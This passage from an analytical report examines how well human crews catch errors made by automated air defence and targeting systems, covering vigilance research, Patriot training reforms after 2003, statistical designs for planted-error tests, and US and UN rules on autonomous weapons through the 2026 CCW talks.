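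Cummings draws a different lesson from social loafing and suggests that involving as few people as possible in a decision could preserve accountability. This makes sense when everyone approves the same proposal from the same information, but a reviewer who has separate evidence and must report on it separately has less opportunity to leave the work to someone else.

### Watch length, rotation and handovers

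European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, followed by a break or another task. The limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, and studies of baggage screening only partly support it. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), screeners doing a simulated task showed no decline in performance over an hour, with or without breaks, although breaks made the work less distressing.

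*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study of 22 screeners who inspected bags at a working airport for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate for planted images stayed steady at low and average workloads. At high workloads, it fell as the session went on, and they spent less time on each bag. Meuter and Lacherez had earlier found a similar pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate dropped from 94 per cent to 92 after 20 minutes and 87 after 30, by which point they were missing about twice as many threats as at the start.

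Buser and colleagues suggest that authorities consider allowing screening sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. Their screeners could stop whenever they felt tired and averaged 35 minutes, so the results for the last part of the hour come mostly from people who felt able to continue. An air defence crew cannot always choose when to stop. The studies suggest basing the length of a watch on workload as well as time, and relieving operators earlier when many tracks need attention.

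Rotation also disrupts air defence more than airport screening. Each bag is a separate case, so a new screener can start at once, but an operator taking over a console has to learn what has been happening in the air. If that takes ten minutes, it uses up half of a 20-minute watch and about 8 per cent of a two-hour one. Very short watches could therefore reduce fatigue but leave operators uninformed for much of each watch.

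Staggered shift changes would keep someone on duty who knows the situation. The outgoing operator could hand over the firing mode, the friendly aircraft still in the air, any doubtful tracks and all known equipment faults, and the incoming operator could repeat them back. These measures are based on the accidents and on Bainbridge's observation about plant operators who came in early. The screening studies did not test handovers, so they give no estimate of how many errors the measures would prevent.

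### Patriot after 2003

After the Patriot shootdowns, a US Army general asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right time when its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, the Army's most important change was to accept that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught trainees how to question the system's classification and identification of a track.

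The reforms changed the content of training more than its length. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened its training, and that most of the changes were additions to older courses. Routine personnel moves still took operators away from the console before they became truly proficient. The Army's inquiry had criticised "rote drills", which prepare crews for expected events but leave them, like the software, prone to fail when something unusual happens. Hawley wanted hands-on training with difficult cases that would teach crews when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely. CSET also recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, though it notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

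Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, but he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. Supervisors have to stay attentive for long periods and maintain a broad understanding of the situation, and people are poor at both. He concludes that expecting reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

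This is the judgement of a specialist with long experience of one weapon, and he gives no catch rate to support it. Some organisations stay alert to rare failures for years, and Hawley names air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. He thinks Patriot units fell short of that standard, so we cannot tell from their record what a crew with longer training and more stable membership might achieve. But the reforms had not removed the problem by the time he wrote. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

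## How can a military test whether operators catch errors, and what do the rules require?

Since Patriot crews had particular trouble when tests departed from the script, a test of how often operators catch errors has to include such departures. Testers have to create these departures deliberately, because operators have nothing to catch while a system works correctly. They also have to test the machine together with its crew and anyone whose permission the crew needs, since an error can get through if any of them fails.

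### Testing the crew and the machine together

An army could run a five-step simulator test to find out how often its air defence crews would stop the system from firing at the wrong aircraft.

1. Testers list the errors a crew should catch, such as an airliner labelled hostile or a false missile track. For each error, they fix the last moment at which stepping in would still prevent harm. Anything later counts as a miss.
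2. They hide these errors among ordinary traffic, at a rate close to the one they expect in service. The crews do not know how many errors there will be or when they will come.
3. They use serving crews with normal training, not the engineers who built the system or a hand-picked best crew. If a real crew would have to call headquarters before stopping an engagement, someone plays headquarters and answers at a realistic speed.
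4. They recreate working conditions, including radio traffic, other duties, faulty equipment and the last hours of a night watch. Placing similar errors early and late in the watch shows how much fatigue matters.
5. They record every catch, every sound engagement that the crew wrongly stops, and the time each intervention takes.

A test should also count the correct engagements a crew stops, because a crew that stops every engagement catches every error. Suppose two crews each face 1,000 engagements, 20 of them wrong. The first crew stops 18 wrong engagements and 98 correct ones, while the second stops 16 wrong and 10 correct. The first crew prevents two more errors but loses 88 more correct engagements, so it did better only if a wrong engagement is more than 44 times as bad as a lost correct one. Commanders have to decide how much worse a wrong engagement is before the test, because afterwards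 they can choose whichever ratio makes the system pass.

Intervention times show how close crews came to failing. If crews have 30 seconds to intervene and usually take 27, they would usually be too late against a slightly faster missile. An average can hide late interventions, since it can be 20 seconds even when one intervention in five comes after the deadline.

Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. Running the same cases through the machine alone shows whether the crew improves on it. Giving them to a crew without the machine's labels shows whether anyone could have caught the errors from the evidence on the screen. Manzey and colleagues included a group without an aid in their life-support experiment for this purpose.

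The same design works for target lists. Testers could add a school that the database wrongly records as a naval facility, give reviewers their usual access to outside evidence, and count how many check that evidence. The test list must never reach a live system, because the planted target could lead to a real strike.

### Ratings, trust and machine accuracy

Testing how often operators catch a system's errors is expensive. Developers can more cheaply ask operators whether a display is easy to use, ask how much they trust the system, or report how often the system is right.

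Operators' ratings of a display, their estimates of an aid's reliability and the system's accuracy do not measure how often operators catch errors. Officers rated one panel of the US Navy's prototype display highly but spent more time on others. In the original flight simulator experiment, people underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed its bad advice. A system that gets 990 of 1,000 identifications right is 99 per cent accurate whether its crew catches all ten errors or none.

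Poor usability ratings can still help designers fix a screen before they pay for a full test, and the machine's error rate still determines how many errors the crew will face.

### Asking operators what they know

Researchers can also measure situation awareness directly. In Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions. An air defence operator might have to mark where each aircraft was, state whether track 27 was climbing, and predict which track would come within range first. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record. The three questions correspond to the three levels of situation awareness, so a wrong answer shows at which level the operator made an error.

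This method produces data quickly, because every freeze yields several answers whether or not the automation has made an error. But blanking the screens makes the questions partly a memory test. An operator who can't recall an altitude may know where to find it, which is often enough. Freezes also interrupt the work, and after a few questions about altitude, operators start to watch altitude more closely.

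Other researchers leave the displays on, ask questions during the task and time the answers. A fast correct answer suggests that the operator already knew the information, while a slower one suggests that they had to look for it. This avoids the memory problem but adds to the operator's workload, and a question about a particular track draws the operator's attention to it. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier still, but their ratings cannot account for information they don't know they missed.

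An operator who answers every probe correctly may still miss an error. They may know that an aircraft is climbing, fail to connect this with the "hostile" label, and let the engagement run. If operators in a test know the altitude in 90 per cent of freezes but stop only 40 per cent of the wrong engagements, a clearer altitude display will not help much. Probes are therefore useful for finding out why crews miss errors, once a catch-rate test has shown that they do.

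### How many errors must a crew catch?

A crew that catches all ten planted errors has not shown that it rarely misses one. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches n independent errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below m, the test must be long enough that a crew with a miss rate of m would pass it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

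(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than 5 per cent of errors, a test needs 59 errors, all of them caught. For 1 per cent, it needs 299. Dividing three by the miss rate gives roughly the number needed (3 / 0.05 = 60). At the same confidence level, catching ten errors out of ten shows only that the miss rate is below about 26 per cent.

Testers can allow a few misses if they plant more errors.

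| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Errors needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Testers have to choose a row before the test starts. If they plant 59 errors, see the crew miss one and then extend the test to 93 errors, the crew gets two chances to pass and the confidence falls below 95 per cent.

The shortest test, which requires a crew to catch 59 errors in a row, also fails many good crews. A crew that misses only 1 per cent of errors has a 55 per cent chance of passing. With 124 errors and two misses allowed, that chance rises to 87 per cent. An army that wants to avoid rejecting sound systems therefore has to run the longer test.

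Participants in the experiments on automation often missed a third of errors or more, so many systems may be unable to achieve a miss rate below 5 per cent. Commanders may then need an estimate of the catch rate more than a pass-or-fail result. If crews catch about 70 per cent of errors, testers can estimate that rate to within roughly ten percentage points by planting 81 errors.

These numbers apply to one kind of error in one set of conditions. A crew that catches 59 false missile tracks has not shown that it can recognise a mislabelled airliner, and a test of four kinds of error needs 59 of each. A software update that changes which errors the machine makes, or how they look on the screen, may invalidate the old result.

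### Keeping the errors rare

Suppose a system misidentifies one track in 1,000 and a crew handles 200 tracks in a four-hour watch. Showing the crew 59 errors would take 59,000 tracks, or 295 watches. If testers raise the rate to one in 20, six watches are enough. But crews would soon learn to expect errors, and because of the low-prevalence effect they would probably catch a larger share than in service.

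One option is to test each of 59 crews once, with a single error after several hours of correct operation. This comes closest to the situation that matters, a first failure after a long run of success, but few armed forces can spare 59 crews to test one kind of error. The result is also an average, so a few very poor crews could go unnoticed.

Giving each crew several errors is cheaper, but the results are no longer independent, because a weak crew tends to miss repeatedly. If each crew sees k errors, and ρ measures how alike results from the same crew are, then

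effective number of errors = total errors / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

With 20 crews, 15 errors each and a modest within-crew correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the 300 errors provide about as much information as 125 independent ones. That is enough to show a miss rate below 5 per cent if crews miss no more than two, but far too few to show a rate below 1 per cent.

Testers can also run the same task at several error rates, such as one in 20, one in 50 and one in 200, and measure how quickly the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. Extending the trend to one in 1,000 involves guesswork, but a steep fall would be a clear warning that operators may miss errors that rare.

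The artificially high error rate matters less when the result is bad. If crews miss many errors when one track in 20 is wrong, they are unlikely to do better when errors are rarer, so testers can fail the design after six watches. A good result at that rate is much weaker evidence that crews will catch rarer errors.

### US policy and the Political Declaration

The Pentagon's main policy on automated weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version issued in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" numerically or require a person to approve every engagement.

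The directive requires that trained operators can readily understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must cover the system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. Testing must also be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, and changes to the system can require new tests. A programme office could use a catch-rate test to show that it meets these requirements. It could also plant no errors and argue that it meets them because trained operators understand the display and can press the stop button.

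The directive also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts from this approval operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or mass attacks, which covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do. These systems must still meet the design and testing requirements, but they do not need the senior review, where an official might ask how often operators catch errors.

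Software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, is not itself a weapon, so the directive may not cover it. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, applies to military AI in general. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They should also test each system rigorously within well-defined uses throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. But the declaration is voluntary, and a state can meet the training provision with a lecture, even though explaining automation bias to crews prevented only some commission errors in Skitka's experiment.

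### What researchers recommended

Two research reports influenced the international debate. One is a 2022 study of interfaces that Puscas wrote for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Puscas treats interface design and operator training as parts of human control, and favours designing systems around their users.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recommends combining three kinds of control. States can restrict the weapon, for example by limiting its targets and how long it operates. They can restrict where it operates, for example by keeping civilians out of the area. They can also give people the means to supervise the weapon and step in. The report recommends that states build these controls into research, development and purchasing.

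The first two kinds of control reduce harm even when operators miss errors. If a weapon may fire only five times before a commander has to renew its authority, a repeated error can cause at most five wrong engagements before the renewal. These limits are also easier to check than a catch rate, because an inspector can read them from the weapon's settings or orders. Neither report sets a catch rate or a minimum time for review.

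### The draft at the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. Every decision needed consensus.

The group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair revised repeatedly. The May 2025 version already called for measures against automation bias. The next main version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft also called for understandable interfaces, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and tests that include realistic simulations. The chair's team presented the changes at a meeting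 in January, which Acheson (2026) covers in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

| | Interfaces | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Readily understandable to trained operators; show system status; clear steps for switching functions on and off | Capabilities and limits in realistic conditions | Realistic conditions and an adapting enemy |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No separate requirement | Limits of the system and the risk of automation bias | Rigorous, within defined uses and throughout the system's life |
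| UN draft (December 2025) | Understandable | Instructions, capabilities and limits | Include realistic simulations of operational use |

None of the three sets a minimum catch rate or review time. They impose or recommend general duties, and the people who run a weapons programme decide what counts as "understandable", "rigorous" or "as much as possible". A crew could therefore miss half of all errors and still meet every duty in the table.

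The draft's scope was also narrow. It covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it would not cover a list that officers approve, like the one that included the school in Minab. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the final definition depends on what a system can do. On that reading, an air defence system with an automatic mode could be covered even while its crew approves each shot.

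### What the 2026 sessions changed

An automatic transcript from the experts' last session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, records a dispute about testing (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Australia wanted the chair to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations". Mexico agreed, arguing that tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might show how a weapon will perform.

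The British argument is reasonable for the machine, since firing trials and past records can show how accurate it is. It works less well for the operator, because measuring how often people catch errors requires them to face errors under realistic conditions, which is either dangerous or very slow outside a simulator.

States also argued over how firmly to word the duty to counter bias. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", arguing that the law of war already requires reducing bias as a precaution. Peru wanted to replace "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible". Neither change would have given inspectors a measurable standard.

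A smaller amendment may matter more. The December draft asked states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. On the session's fourth day, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair said that understanding "is difficult to ensure" and had changed the text to require only that it be possible. A state can use a manual to show that a weapon can be understood, but it would have to test a tired crew to find out whether they understand it.

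The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. States discussed it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The agreed elements, which the chair called "a monumental result", include a definition of autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk. The chair's summary did not mention automation bias. France said the report left out the technical characteristics of tests, among other things, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgement in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

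### The November review conference

Support for a treaty had been growing before the review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A UN General Assembly resolution had asked for the elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiations". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft, up from the 42 that had joined a statement to that effect a year earlier. At the conference, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

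Countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the proposal at about two in the morning on the last night was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for a newsletter from an advocacy group that supports a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thöni, likewise says in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

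The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. It also creates no new duty to test operators, and any state can block such a duty later because the talks still need consensus.

### Binding rules or national discretion

Supporters of binding rules worry that states will otherwise interpret the law in their own ways. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. South Africa thought continuing this way would be hard to justify after a decade. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but would accept one that also contained political commitments. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called for states to negotiate a legally binding instrument from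 the draft. The coalition also wanted to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of the section on testing, training and bias, because the phrase separates those measures from legal duties.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It argues that existing law applies to these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. India pointed out that states face different threats and that the technology is changing quickly. It preferred to keep deliberating and to compare how states apply the agreed elements at home.

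Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that American delegates argued in 2025 that existing law does not require "human control" and that states mean different things by the term. They wanted the group to spell out what the law already requires and which measures help states comply. By September 2026, the United States had praised the agreed text on control and human judgement, but it still wanted more time for technical work and proposed that states voluntarily share how they meet their obligations.

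States have a strong case for setting their own pass marks. A catch rate that crews can achieve when reviewing a target list over two days may be impossible when a missile arrives in 60 seconds, and the acceptable rate of wrong overrides depends on the threat. These differences are a much weaker reason not to measure the rates. A rule could require each state to test its crews with planted errors and give the results to the officials who conduct its legal reviews, while letting the state choose the pass mark.

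Secrecy is the main obstacle to going further, because an enemy could learn from a published catch rate which errors a crew tends to miss. States could exchange test methods without the results. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would allow this, as would a British suggestion that states share how they carry out legal reviews. Outsiders could then judge whether a test used serving crews, rare errors and enough trials, though they would have to trust the military about the result.
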